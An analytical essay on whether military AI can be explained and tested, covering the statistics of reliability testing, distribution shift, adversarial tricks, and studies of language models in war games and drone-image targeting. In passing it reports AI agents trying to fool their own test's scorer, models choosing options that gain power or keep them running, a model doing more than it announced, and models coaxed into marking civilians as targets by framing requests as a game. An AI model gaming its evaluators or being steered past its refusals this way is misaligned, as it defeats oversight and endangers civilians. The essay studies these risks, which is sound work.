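Armed forces rely on much that they cannot fully explain. Commanders send soldiers into battle without seeing into their minds. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before pharmacologists knew how it relieves pain. On this view, an army should ask for a long record of good results in varied conditions and for staff who know the system well, rather than a full explanation. A full explanation might also come too late. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Andrew Rebera point out that developers may retrain a model within weeks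 or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the old version.

Wood has developed his comparison with dogs into a proposal he calls humans-as-handlers. Soldiers who work with an opaque system would be more like handlers of a combat assault dog than users of a tool. They would join while the system was still in training, find out what data it was learning from, watch it make mistakes and try to trick it into more. On an operation, they would decide when it was safe to "take off the leash", could halt a strike, and would answer for the result. Afterwards they would help technicians find out what had gone wrong and have a say in any retraining. An army can't buy a trained dog and expect it to obey a stranger, and Wood thinks the same is true of AI.

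Wood concedes that the comparison with dogs has limits. Unlike a dog's mistake, an error in networked software can spread to every vehicle that runs it. Handlers would also have to look for different warning signs, because software goes wrong through bad or poisoned data rather than fear or frenzy. Soldiers' attachment to machines is another danger, since armies want machines to be expendable. He recalls a bomb-disposal soldier who, in tears, brought a damaged robot to the repair shop and asked whether "Scooby-Doo" could be put back together.

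The proposal suits a purpose-built target recogniser better than a language model. Developers train general models mainly for civilian customers, and military staff do not take part. They could join later fine-tuning or the integrator's work, but by then most of the model's behaviour is set. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one kind of military AI may not apply to another; the same is true of remedies.

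Wood also supports the opposing case. He and Rebera write that opacity can prevent users from knowing what would cause a system to make a mistake, and so from limiting its use to safe conditions. Amodei made a similar point about civilian life in 2025, writing that many safety-critical fields did not use AI at all because nobody could fully set the limits of its behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm. Less than a year later, Central Command was using Claude to write assessments. Amodei has a commercial interest in his argument, since Anthropic hopes that interpretability will give it an advantage over competitors.

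Those who insist on explanation also argue that, without knowing what caused a fault, developers can't be sure they have fixed it and investigators will struggle to say who was responsible.

### A classifier that is right for the wrong reason

Suppose a developer trains an image classifier to tell mobile missile launchers from civilian lorries, using 1,000 photographs of each. Of the launcher photographs, 950 were taken on bare earth during exercises, and 950 of the lorry photographs were taken on paved roads. The classifier learns to call anything on bare earth a launcher. On new photographs with the same mix, it is right 95 per cent of the time.

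Then a war begins, and air strikes cut the main roads, so 60 per cent of the civilian lorries move onto dirt tracks. The enemy parks 70 per cent of its launchers on concrete, under bridges and in depots. The classifier now labels 60 per cent of the lorries as launchers and misses 70 per cent of the real launchers. Given equal numbers of each, it is right 35 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

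Its test record did not reveal this, and more photographs of the same kind would only have made everyone more confident. Wood's handler would have had a better chance of finding the fault, because he might have parked a launcher on tarmac if told to trick the classifier. But he would have had to think of changing the ground before the season, the paint, the height of the camera and many other things. He might also get little warning of an error in the field, since a classifier may assign the same high confidence to a wrong label as to a right one, whereas a dog handler can often see that the dog is distracted.

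An interpretability researcher would look for the features that lead to the label "launcher", much as earlier researchers traced the car unit to the wheels. If she found a feature for bare earth and the labels changed when she weakened it, the commander would know not to trust the classifier where there was bare earth. The developer would know which photographs to add to the training data, and the researcher could repeat the test on the retrained version. A developer who knew only that the classifier had picked out the wrong lorry near a certain village might add pictures of that village without knowing whether they would fix the error.

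Her finding would also affect who takes the blame. Wood holds the handler responsible for the system's mistakes. That is fair if the handler knew of the weakness or could have discovered it. But if nobody had told him how lopsided the photographs were, most of the responsibility would lie with the people who assembled and approved them. Investigators who didn't know about the bare earth would probably blame whoever was closest to the strike.

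Finding one shortcut does not rule out another, such as a reliance on long shadows. The researcher would also want to confirm her result with new photographs of launchers on tarmac and lorries on earth. Anyone can run that test without looking inside the model, but she knew to choose it from thousands of possible tests because of her explanation. Tested reliability can justify using a system that nobody fully understands, provided that someone has looked for the cues it relies on and tested it where those cues mislead. Developers of a target classifier should have to do at least that much, but they should not have to give a complete account of its workings, since nobody can yet supply one.

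### Explanations after the fact

An officer is more likely to see a post-hoc explanation on screen, which software generates after the model produces its output. For an image, this is often a heat map of the areas that most affected the label. A map that highlighted the ground instead of the lorry would have exposed the bare-earth fault in minutes. But if the classifier had relied on green paint, the map would have highlighted the vehicle, and an officer could easily have taken that as proof that the classifier had recognised a launcher.

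A language model can explain its decisions in words, but a persuasive explanation may not reflect the actual cause. If asked why it flagged a lorry as a launcher, the model might mention a launch tube because people usually mention one when they describe launchers. Self-reports can still be somewhat informative. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers inserted known concepts into a model's activations, asked it about its internal state, and found that it had a limited ability to report those concepts.

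But a model can also use information without having it available to report. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, Claude supplied an adjective, yet the lens never showed "adjective" as it read the passage. The term did appear when they asked what part of speech would come next, so the question had changed what the model held in reportable form. When an officer asks a model for its reasons after a strike, it may therefore reason about the case anew, without any record of its original reasoning.

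Wood accepts that explanations can help a handler who already knows the system. He also warns that they can create a false sense of security and weaken the handler's instincts, and that a system that gives wrong explanations may lose more trust than one that gives none. He wants experiments with real teams, some with explanations and some without. That is the right test because what matters in practice is whether officers catch more errors when they have an explanation.

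The need for an explanation also depends on whether someone can check the output another way. In an example from Wood and Rebera, a security service's recognition system flags an unarmed man as a threat. A guard looks at the video, sees no weapon and leaves him alone, without needing to know why the system flagged him. If the same software guides an autonomous weapon beyond radio range, nobody can check the video in time, so someone has to find the fault before launch.

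## Can tests show how a system will behave on the battlefield?

Armed forces test a system to find its faults before using it in war. A good result is stronger evidence when there are more trials and when they closely resemble real use. Even if the tests match real use exactly, a test record without failures supports weaker claims than most people expect.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its uses. Suppose also that every trial is independent of the others and takes place in the same conditions as real use. The system then gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen no failures wants to know how high p could be before such a lucky run became hard to believe. If she draws the line at a 5 per cent chance, the highest believable p is the solution of

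$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives only an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. Drug-safety specialists apply the same rule to side effects that nobody saw in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make some of these effects look more common than they are.

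A target-recognition system that completes 3,000 trials without an error could therefore still fail once in 1,000 uses. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 uses is 63 per cent (1 − 0.999^1000). For that chance to be under 1 per cent, the failure rate has to be below about 1 in 100,000, and showing this takes about 300,000 trials without an error. The United States carried out about 900 strikes in the first twelve hours of the war with Iran, so 1,000 uses is not many.

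A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the ceiling on the failure rate to about 1 in 630. The trials also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange. Three thousand photographs of the same ten vehicles are closer to ten trials than to 3,000. The number of different scenarios therefore matters more than how often a tester repeats each one.

### Why testing alone cannot prove very high reliability

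Aviation engineers ran into this problem decades ago. A common requirement for the most critical equipment on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. At NASA, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) how long it would take to test for a similar figure, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for a single failure is about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system running, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

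Finding and fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend had continued, programmers would have met the target after 23 fixes, but the later bugs would have been so rare that finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

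Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command-and-control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. This is probably because the faults that cause failures most often show up first, so each later fix reduces the failure rate by less.

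They also worked out what a period of faultless running is worth to someone who knows nothing else about a system. If it has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

If a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, an observer who knows nothing else about it can expect a 50 per cent chance of another 1,000 hours without failure, and a 9 per cent chance of another 10,000. Justifying more confidence than this requires other knowledge about the system. Bridge engineers, for example, know that a bridge that holds twice its normal load will also hold the normal one. According to Littlewood and Strigini, software has no equivalent of load. It fails when particular combinations of events occur, so an image-recognition system that handles difficult pictures may still fail on an easy one.

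A developer's good record gives only limited assurance about its next product. If its last n products have all met a requirement, and nothing else is known, the formula in the same paper gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will too. After five successes in a row, the chance of failure is still one in seven. Retraining causes a related problem, because the only way to be confident that a repair has not introduced a new fault is to run the repaired system for a long time, and developers of language models replace the whole model every few months.

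An army could reasonably argue that its systems don't need to meet airliner standards. Military systems often have lower safety requirements than civilian ones, because simple, conservative designs may be safer to operate but easier for an enemy to defeat. According to a National Academies study of AI testing for the US Air Force, users can be expected to judge a new system against how well the job was done before AI. That is a sensible standard for everyday accuracy, and tests can show whether a system meets it. By the rule of three, about 60 trials without an error are enough to show that a recogniser is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. But it takes far more trials to rule out a rare error that kills a family or brings another country into the war, and comparing average accuracy reveals little about the risk of such errors.

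Computers can run 300,000 trials of an image recogniser overnight if the pictures are labelled. But somebody has to decide whether each answer is right, as Butler and Finelli noted, and a written intelligence assessment comes with no correct answer to compare it with. At ten minutes each, checking 300,000 assessments would take one person nearly 30 years of full-time work. An army could have a second model check them, but that model's mistakes would then affect the result.

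In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They thought the doubt was now whether anyone could trust the simulated environment and the scorer that marks the answers. OpenAI's agents gave a reason for this doubt in July 2026, when they set out to fool the scorer of their own test. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what tests can prove, because they thought the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone is willing to pay for.

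### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

An ordinary safety test records only whether a request produced bad behaviour. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each request is to produce it, which they call the request's elicitation probability. This lets developers learn more from a small test. A request may get a harmless reply 99 times and a harmful one the hundredth time, so the estimates can show which requests came close to producing bad behaviour even when the test records no failures.

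They start with a sample of requests of the kind the model will receive in use. For each one, they either calculate the probability of a particular harmful reply from the model's word probabilities, or collect many replies and count the harmful ones. They then convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with p. Let ψₙ be the score that only one request in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, for which high scores lie close to a straight line:

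$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\psi_n + b$$

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to a much larger n. Converted back into probabilities, the line becomes a power law, in which C and k are positive constants that follow from a and b:

$$-\log p_n = Cn^{-k}$$

Suppose the worst request in 100 has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 per cent chance. The left side is then about 6.9 for the first and 4.6 for the second, so it shrinks by a third for every tenfold increase in n. Two more tenfold increases bring it to about 2.05, so the worst request in 100,000 should produce the behaviour 13 per cent of the time. The developer can make this forecast without having seen the behaviour in any reply.

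Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, forecasts were that close 72 per cent of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter because they may lead a developer to release the model.

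They also gave Claude 100,000 sets of instructions for ordinary jobs, such as medical or business assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option would gain it power or keep it running. Their forecasts of the highest probability that Claude would choose that option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that a multiple-choice answer may not show what a model would do when it has tools and a long task.

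An error of a factor of ten is large, but the forecast is still useful, because a count of 900 clean replies would give no information about the worst of 90,000 requests. However, a fit to ten scores depends heavily on which requests happened to be in the sample, and Jones and colleagues never checked a forecast at more than a thousand times the size of the test. The greatest weakness is that they assumed later requests would come from the same source as the test requests, and that nobody would adjust a request after seeing the model's reply. An intelligence staff could meet the first condition by testing with its own past requests, though those might be out of date by the first week of a war.

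### When conditions change

So far the trials have been a fair sample of real use. In war they seldom are. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in another, because nobody knew how to measure the difference between the two. A little algebra shows why that is so damaging. Let u be the share of cases in the field that are unlike anything in the tests. The failure rate in the field is then

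$$p_{\text{field}} = (1-u)\,p_{\text{tested}} + u\,q$$

where q is the failure rate in the unfamiliar cases. Suppose 300,000 clean trials have shown that the failure rate in familiar cases is below 1 in 100,000, and that only 1 per cent of cases in the field are unfamiliar. If the system fails in all of those, its failure rate in the field is about 1 in 100, a thousand times the ceiling from the tests. More trials of the same kind will not lower it. And nobody knows u or q before the fighting starts.

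Distribution shift can do harm even when each object looks exactly as it did in the test. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of missile launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of lorries. In a test with 1,000 of each, it raises 900 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 99 per cent of its alarms are right. In a district with 10 launchers and 10,000 lorries, it raises 9 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so only 8 per cent are right. The detector is as accurate on each type of vehicle as before, but launchers made up half the vehicles in the test and make up only about 0.1 per cent of those in the district.

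*Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel's (2021) study for UNIDIR, traces many failures of autonomous systems to the data they collect in combat. That data has to be complete, accurate and similar to the data from development, and war makes all three harder to achieve. He concludes that such systems will inevitably fail in ways that no one can anticipate. According to UNIDIR (2021), he considers this unique to autonomous systems, but Butler and Finelli's results for ordinary software make that doubtful.

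An experimental target-recognition program became much less accurate when the US Air Force changed the sensor supplying its data, in a test made public in December 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the service first gave the program data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant, then data from one that looked almost straight down at several missiles. Accuracy fell to about 25 per cent, although the program's stated confidence was 90 per cent. "It was confidently wrong," said Major General Daniel Simpson, who blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

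The false confidence was worse than the low accuracy, and Simpson thought so too. An officer can work with a poor recogniser if it marks its doubtful labels, because he knows which ones to check. If he had set this program to show only labels with a confidence above 85 per cent, he would probably still have seen most of the wrong ones. The experiment has limits as evidence. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it doesn't show which change caused the failure, and Defense One doesn't report how many trials there were. The program is also five years old and was never a finished product. The 25 per cent figure came from a test, although Military Times has since described it as a result from real conditions.

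Testing a system in every condition that might matter would take a very large number of trials. Suppose a recogniser has to work at four viewing angles, in four kinds of weather, on five kinds of terrain, in four seasons and against three kinds of camouflage. That makes 960 combinations. Showing that the error rate is below 1 per cent in each would take 300 trials without an error per combination, or 288,000 in all. Suitable images are also scarce. A self-driving car company can collect more by sending out more cars with cameras, but Defense One notes that pictures of pedestrians are much easier to come by than pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles. Armed forces have a great deal of overhead imagery and little of any other kind, so developers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial images. Good results on artificial images of missiles in fog don't establish that a recogniser will work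 on real ones.

Official measures of readiness don't account for this problem. The Pentagon rates new technology on a scale from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the finished system has worked in real operations. Level 7 requires demonstrating a prototype in an operational environment, but one successful demonstration in clear weather covers only one of the 960 combinations. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* points out that an AI model can reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

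### Accuracy figures from the field

Published performance figures for systems in service are rare. The best known are for Maven and come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

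These numbers predate Maven's wartime role in 2026, and they measure how well it labelled objects, not how good Claude's assessments were. Image recognition has very likely improved since, though Military Times was still citing the numbers after the war with Iran had begun. They are also hard to interpret. Military Times gives no bad-weather figure for the analysts, who presumably did worse in fog too. A single accuracy figure also doesn't separate the tanks that Maven missed from the tractors it called tanks, and the second kind of error is much worse for the people on the ground.

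The figures do show how large the effect is. A commander who knew only the 60 per cent figure would expect two errors in five, but in bad weather he would get more than two in three. He could plan for that if he had a separate figure for each kind of weather, and these take little work to report once the tests are done.

Evidence from Ukraine supports the same conclusion but is less precise. Ihor Matviyuk runs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company whose partly autonomous drones are used at the front. He told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets, because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works well in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the outlet leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

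His figure is one manufacturer's estimate, and he doesn't say how he arrived at it. But he sells these drones and has no obvious reason to understate what they can do. His distinction between a large offensive and a camouflaged front line is more useful than an average because a commander can use it to decide when to switch the function off. American planners might have learned from it that their systems would find Iran's fixed bases more easily than dispersed and hidden forces, but not whether a building on a base's former land was still military, which was what mattered in the strike on the school at Minab.

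### Enemies who look for the weakness

Unlike fog, an enemy deliberately tries to fool a system, which makes a failure rate measured in tests unreliable. Suppose one camouflage pattern in a thousand hides a tank from a recogniser. In a test with random patterns, the recogniser misses about 0.1 per cent of tanks. An enemy who tries a thousand patterns has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, by the same calculation as before. If he finds one, he can paint it on all his tanks, and the recogniser will miss nearly all of them.

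He doesn't need to understand the model to do this, only to see whether each attempt succeeded. If a military product contains a language model closely related to a public one, he may be able to do some of the searching on the public version.

Researchers have carried out such tricks with only tape or paper. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a team that put tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign so that the 3 looked a little like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated towards 85. Others stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and an image recogniser classified it as an iPod. These were civilian systems from 2021 or earlier, and developers have had time to deal with those particular tricks. An enemy can also corrupt a model's inputs without tampering with the model itself, for example by sending a scout drone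 a false position from a nearby mobile-phone mast.

Red-teaming, in which testers play the enemy, can prove that a system has a weakness but not that it has none, because other testers might find one with different methods or more time. Jones and colleagues make a similar point about automated searches for bad behaviour, which can find cases too rare to matter and still miss the real problem by looking in the wrong place.

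Finding a weakness in advance is valuable even if nobody can fix it. In an October 2020 presentation, an executive of a military sensor company praised an algorithm's ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Video from the presentation showed the algorithm marking a tree and a man in a car park as identical targets, Popular Science reports. Soldiers who know about this mistake can watch for it. If no test had revealed it, they would have had no reason to doubt the label until after they had fired.

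The developer can collect pictures of the new camouflage and retrain the system, but the enemy can then change the camouflage again. When this happens, accuracy figures from even a careful pre-war test are out of date within weeks, and it is more useful to know how fast the developer can retest.

### Machines and people that fail together

The usual way to deal with an unreliable component is to add a second one that checks it. In military AI, the second component is often a person. This works less well if the person and the AI system tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

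Suppose nine images in ten are easy, and the software and the analyst each get 1 per cent of those wrong. The tenth is hard, because of smoke or camouflage, and each gets half of those wrong. Overall, each is wrong about 5.9 per cent of the time. Both are wrong on about 1 image in 40, compared with 1 in 290 if their errors were unrelated. This happens even though neither influences the other, because the same images are hard for both. Littlewood and Strigini gave this explanation for why separately written versions of a program fail together more often than engineers had hoped. Automation bias further weakens the human check.

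Separate tests of the software and the analyst would each give an error rate of 5.9 per cent, and multiplying the two rates would make the pair look seven times safer than it is. Only a test of the two together, on hard cases, would give the right figure. Such a test may also reveal behaviour that nobody planned for. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that some years ago, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried out AI assistants in fighter cockpits, at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help.

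Errors also pass from one system to the next. Holland Michel gave Popular Science the example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly reports an area as almost empty of civilians. The soldiers who receive the report see no sign of the error, and in a fast-moving fight they may have no time to look for one. Testing the drone and the soldiers' weapons separately would not show how an error in the drone's report affects the use of those weapons. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes a case in which an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet. The RAF's inquiry likewise found a combination of causes, including the way the system classified targets and the rules for firing.

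One way to limit the problem is to give AI narrow jobs. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Luke Cropsey of the US Air Force argues that operators can check the software's work if they have a good sense of what the result should look like. Narrow jobs that operators can check are probably the best protection available for now, and they are also easier to test because they involve fewer combinations of conditions. This approach suits a tool that estimates fuel needs much better than a general language model, which an army buys so that staff can ask it things they cannot easily work out themselves.

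Testing can also continue after a system enters service. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probabilities in real use, where distribution shift is less of a problem because the system is handling actual requests. An army could similarly compare target labels with what its troops later find on the ground. But after an air strike deep in enemy territory, there may be nobody to check. If the army then counts every strike without a complaint as a success, undiscovered mistakes will raise the system's recorded success rate.

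## How do language models behave in simulated crises and wars?

Questions such as how to respond to a naval blockade have no agreed correct answer, so researchers test how language models handle them in war games, where players act as governments or commanders and respond to a crisis turn by turn. The researchers measure how violent the models' choices are, whether those choices would break the laws of war, and how much they vary between runs.

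### The first games

Later studies followed the approach of *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. Rivera's team had language models play eight nations, some of which wanted to overturn the existing order and some to keep it, and scored how far each model escalated the conflict over time. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), several models tended to escalate.

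Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to how the researchers framed the scenario. Shrivastava and colleagues reported that year that models gave inconsistent answers to the same crisis. Inconsistency is a worse problem for prediction than aggression, because a planner can allow for a model that always leans towards force.

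### Choosing what to bomb

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, by Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute, adapts Rivera's game to study which targets models attack. In each game, one model played all six fictional nations in an air war lasting 14 turns. Each nation could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Five were strikes on civilian sites, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Another five were strikes on sites with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power stations, which an army may lawfully attack in some circumstances. Drinkall ran the game 30 times each with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

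His main measure, the civilian target rate, is the average number of strikes on civilian sites per run:

$$\text{CTR} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} C_r$$

R is the number of runs, and C_r is the number of such strikes in run r. The rate was 3.47 for Llama, 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini. With so few runs, only the gap between Llama and Gemini was statistically significant.

Six nations taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 choices per run, and random choices would produce an average of 42 civilian strikes. All three models therefore avoided civilian sites most of the time. But the strikes were spread unevenly across runs. Gemini attacked civilian sites in only 5 of its 30 runs, with an average of more than five strikes in each of those. Llama did so in 20 runs, also with an average of about five strikes in each. The two models differed mainly in how often attacks on civilians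 began. Several strikes may have occurred in the same run because one nation's attack led others to retaliate in kind. Someone who tested Gemini with ten runs would have had a 16 per cent chance of seeing no civilian strikes.

The models' choices also became more harmful as the war went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected death toll based on three past attacks on similar sites, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average for the chosen targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. He acknowledges that the tolls are rough estimates, but the upward trend appeared in all three models.

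A test made up of separate questions could not have detected that trend, and several benchmarks of military decision-making take this form. One from Scale AI has 400 expert-written diplomatic crises. ARMOR 2025, which appeared in April 2026, tests 21 commercial models with 519 questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, according to gentic.news. Such benchmarks are easy to repeat after every model update, but they are less suited to predicting how a model will behave two weeks into a war it has been helping to plan.

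Drinkall also tested for regional bias by splitting the games equally between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, with the scenario otherwise identical. The region made no significant difference to strikes on civilian sites. However, Gemini attacked dual-use sites 82 per cent more often in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, and Llama 48 per cent more often in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. An army that tested a planning tool on a South China Sea scenario could therefore underestimate how often the tool would propose bombing dual-use sites, such as power stations, elsewhere.

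Drinkall thinks it plausible that the risks would survive retraining for military use, but he does not claim that his results predict what military versions of these models would do. Rerunning the games on a retrained version would show whether the risks remain.

### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time.

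The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne assigned each option a number, up to 1,000, for his analysis but gave the models only verbal descriptions. Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline written into the scenario.

By his count, 95 per cent of the games included the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are less powerful and meant for the battlefield. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) conveys how the press took the finding. But each game had two players, and it was enough for one of them to cross the threshold. If every player did so three times in four, independently of the other, about 94 per cent of games would still be nuclear. The models differed considerably:

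| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Crossed the tactical nuclear threshold | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 79% | 29% | 7% |

The count of tactical use also appears to include every action numbered 450 or higher. At least two of these actions, Strategic Nuclear Threat (850) and Final Nuclear Warning (950), are named as threats, and Claude described the first as "staying below actual nuclear use". A model that made such a threat without using a weapon would apparently still count as having used one, so the share of games in which a model used a weapon may be lower than 95 per cent.

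The rules rewarded force as well. On each turn, the side that chose the more violent action gained territory in proportion to how much more violent it was, and a large enough lead won the game. Eight of the options were concessions of some kind, and no model ever chose one. Payne finds this puzzling and suggests that training may leave models unable to capitulate, or that they may consider any concession ruinous to their reputation. A simpler reason probably explains at least part of it: conceding made a side more likely to lose, and the models could see after each turn how the territory had shifted.

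All three models played under the same scoring rules, though, so the rules can't explain the differences between them. In one scenario about an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats in a 16-turn game, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert. The rules also don't explain why GPT-5.2 changed so much under a deadline. It crossed the nuclear threshold in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one, counting its game against itself as two appearances. If the appearances were independent, a split this uneven would arise by chance about 3 times in 1,000. As Payne points out, the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so other details may have contributed.

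The opposing models failed to predict the change, even though they had a record of GPT-5.2's moves and had to forecast the next one. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly done less than it threatened. On the nineteenth turn, Gemini cited that pattern and predicted a conventional offensive, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign. A developer that had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have made the same mistake. So would anyone who relied on an earlier study by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, which covered nearly 32,000 decisions in a simpler game and found OpenAI's models highly cooperative, even when opponents exploited them.

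At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but once the conflict became more serious, it usually did more than it had announced. A tester who checked Claude's honesty only in minor disputes would have trusted it too much.

Payne also built accidents into the game. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more violent, and only the side that took the action knew the escalation was unintended. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in one game, by the fourth turn. GPT-5.2 started two all-out wars, both through these accidents. In one game it had chosen the Final Nuclear Warning, and in the other a nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". A perfect forecast of GPT-5.2's choices would therefore have missed how those two games ended, because the outcome also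 depended on how its orders were carried out.

Payne suspects that OpenAI's training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute prohibition, because human raters tend to reward restraint. He can't confirm this from outside the company. OpenAI's method of predicting a model's behavior, which replays ordinary conversations, probably wouldn't have revealed the change, because few of those conversations involve a nuclear standoff with a deadline.

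### Marking targets in pictures

In November 2026, Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, published tests of much newer models on a more routine military task. Vals asked models from eight companies to pick out military targets in drone and satellite images, according to El Financiero's *Modelos de IA de Anthropic y OpenAI identifican a civiles como objetivos* (2026). Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian report, lists the number of models as 14 and describes a virtual battlefield in eastern Ukraine with nearly 200 camera views. Vals also used real footage.

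UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* reports that the models usually refused to decide on a strike but often agreed to mark possible targets. According to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71 per cent of its responses to plain requests about the drone scenes. In some frames, it marked ambulances, medical staff and other civilians. Several models marked soldiers who were surrendering.

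A refusal to order strikes offers little protection if the same model will draw up the target list. Dorsey (2026) similarly argues in *Testing the Limits* that when AI companies set limits on military use, they concentrate on extreme cases such as fully autonomous weapons. This diverts attention, she says, from the tools they are helping to build now, which select and rank targets for people to approve.

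Refusals depended heavily on the wording of the request, and also on how the images looked. Albeu reports that when the researchers presented the exercise as a game, the share of responses that marked a target rose from 6 to 92 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and from 36 to 82 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5. In one series of tests, Opus 5.5 refused about 90 per cent of the time, but only about 20 per cent when the same scenes looked like game graphics. *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half of the commercial models identified targets immediately, and almost all did so if told it was for a game.

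The results changed just as much between versions. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6 per cent of its responses to satellite images, compared with 92 per cent for Opus 5.5. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44 to 13 per cent. Tests of one version of either model would have badly misled an army that then received the next.

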